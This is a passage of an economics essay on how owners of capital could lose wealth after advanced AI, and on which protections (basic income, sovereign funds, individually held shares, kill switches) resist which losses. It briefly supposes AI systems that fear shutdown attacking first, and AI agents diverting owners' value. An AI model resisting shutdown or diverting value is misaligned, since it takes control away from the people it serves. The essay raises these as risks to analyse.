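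A rise in rates also hurts people who have already made long-term loans. An inflation-linked bond with a single payment due in ten years would lose about 60 percent of its market price if real rates rose from 3 to 13 percent. Savers with short-term deposits would benefit quickly, provided their banks could pay the new rates.

In a boom, a cap on interest rates could cost savers a great deal even if their savings kept their purchasing power. Suppose the free-market real rate is 31 percent but a rule holds it at zero. After ten years, $1,000 still buys what it did before, but at the free-market rate it could have grown to about $14,900 in real terms. If the economy has grown by 30 percent a year, the saver's share of it has fallen by 93 percent. Prices need not have risen much, so many savers might not notice the loss.

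Those who did notice would want to buy shares instead, and AI advisers could help them switch quickly. A government would therefore need barriers like those of the 1940s, such as limits on moving money or rules that made pension funds hold its bonds. Shares might also lose value. Chow and colleagues find that fast growth could raise or lower share prices, because future profits would be larger but high interest rates would make them worth less today.

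### Whether owners could tell what they had lost

Ana, the saver with the capped deposit, could at least compare her bank statement with the price of food. Cheap, convincing AI forgeries could take away even that check. Someone whose home network was infected might see a false share price, along with forged news reports explaining the crash and forged videos of commentators they trust. They might give up on a holding that was still valuable, or never learn that someone else had sold it.

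A company's main owners may not need an elaborate deception to take value from small shareholders. They could buy out those shareholders at a low price, or pay themselves high salaries instead of paying everyone dividends. The law already restricts such practices, but shareholders have to discover a loss before they can sue over it. AI systems could make losses harder to discover by making the transactions so complicated that few people would understand them.

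Erosion would be more attractive if people were less likely to notice it. With the figures used earlier, which gave people a one in ten chance of noticing, erosion was profitable until they could do $400 of damage in retaliation. If the chance fell to one in a hundred, that limit would rise to $4,000, so the threat of retaliation would protect people much less.

Forgery could also make erosion harder to distinguish from seizure. If a share register existed in two versions and no court could tell which was real, an owner might still have legal title but be unable to prove it.

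Reliable information might not disappear. Text has always been easy to fake, so people learned to rely on banks, auditors and newspapers that would suffer if caught lying. AI could also make honest checks much cheaper. Cavallo checked Argentina's official inflation figures against shop prices, and an AI assistant could do the same for any saver who asked. Much depends on whether owners have AI systems as capable as those of the managers they are checking.

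Small owners would still need to work together. Suppose managers divert 2 percent of a company's value each year and an audit costs $1 million. Someone with $10,000 of shares loses $200 a year and will not pay for the audit. A fund would need to own at least $50 million of the shares for its yearly losses to equal the cost of the audit.

A public register could prevent some kinds of fraud more cheaply. Arbel and colleagues want one that lists the owners of every AI-run company and the digital keys of the agents that may act for it. A buyer could confirm almost instantly, for example, that an agent had permission to spend up to $10,000. This would help stop an impostor from selling the company's assets, but it would not show that an authorised manager had sold them too cheaply.

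In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their AI agents. When all firms do this, they hire more workers and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets some of the benefit. Owners do better if they fund the verification by buying a little less AI capacity, but they would have to act together.

### Which protections would resist which losses

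Governments could give people income, or they could give them some control over the capital that produces it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they provide. Philanthropy, which depends on the owners of robots continuing to give, provides the least. A universal basic income comes next, followed by sovereign wealth funds, through which the state owns capital, and then universal basic capital, which gives each person their own shares. People would have the most control if they also had "kill switches" to shut down or even destroy their own machines.

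The assessments in this table are inferences from how each form of erosion works. Trammell and Ho don't test these proposals against the different forms.

| Proposal | Losses it resists best | Losses it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Share dilution, bad investments | Smaller payments, or inflation if the payment is a fixed sum |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Diversion by managers, missed growth in private firms | Misuse of the fund by the government |
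| Individually held shares | Inflation, cuts in government payments | Dilution, withheld dividends, special share classes |
| Individually held machines with kill switches | Seizure, withheld income | Growth of new capital without switches |

#### Basic income

The usual objection to a basic income is that the state might stop paying once it no longer needed people's work. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people who do little paid work, especially the old. Rich taxpayers may resent this, but their taxes also fund the legal system that would punish them if they refused to pay.

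A payment set at a fixed percentage of GDP would grow with the economy, and inflation could not reduce its real value for long. Everyone would receive the same amount, so any cut would be easy to see. A government could still understate GDP, as Argentina understated inflation. People could use their payments to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho note that some would save too little because they trusted the payments to continue.

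#### Sovereign wealth funds

A large public fund could afford to investigate managers and could invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into. It would still receive its dividends if a company moved abroad to avoid tax. Korinek and Lockwood add that public ownership works as insurance, since it pays little if AI has less effect than expected and a lot if AI transforms the economy.

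The fund's weakness is that the government controls its money. The government could make the fund buy government bonds at low rates, as Spain did with its pension reserve. People might not feel the loss for decades, so a fund is more exposed to hidden erosion than a monthly payment.

#### Individually held shares

With universal basic capital, dividends go directly to each person, and the government can't decide to stop paying them. But a company could still issue cheap shares to insiders or keep its profits instead of paying them out. If everyone's free shares were a separate, non-voting class, a board could reduce their value without hurting any other owner. If they were identical to the shares that AI systems and founders held, the same abuses would hurt those owners too.

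Some versions would limit share sales to prevent people from spending their capital too soon. The same limit would keep them from selling their shares in a company whose managers were taking its profits. Letting people exchange one company's shares for another's, but not for cash, would avoid much of this problem.

#### Kill switches

Switching off machines would be a modern form of strike. Trammell and Ho present this mainly as an extreme example, and they warn that devices for destroying important equipment would be very dangerous if governments introduced them badly. They also suggest that widespread control over capital could protect everyone, including those who own none, from domination by a few rich owners.

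The switches would give people more leverage, which would make open seizure less profitable. That could lead those in power to choose erosion instead, unless the possible damage was so great that they left people's property alone. The switches could also backfire, because AI systems that feared being switched off might attack first.

The switches would soon lose much of their force if they covered only existing machines. If capital grew by 30 percent a year and none of the new machines had switches, the switches would cover less than a tenth of all capital after nine years, even if nobody removed any. To keep the same leverage, people would need a rule that gave them a part of each new generation of machines, and they would have to pass it while they still had enough power to enforce it.
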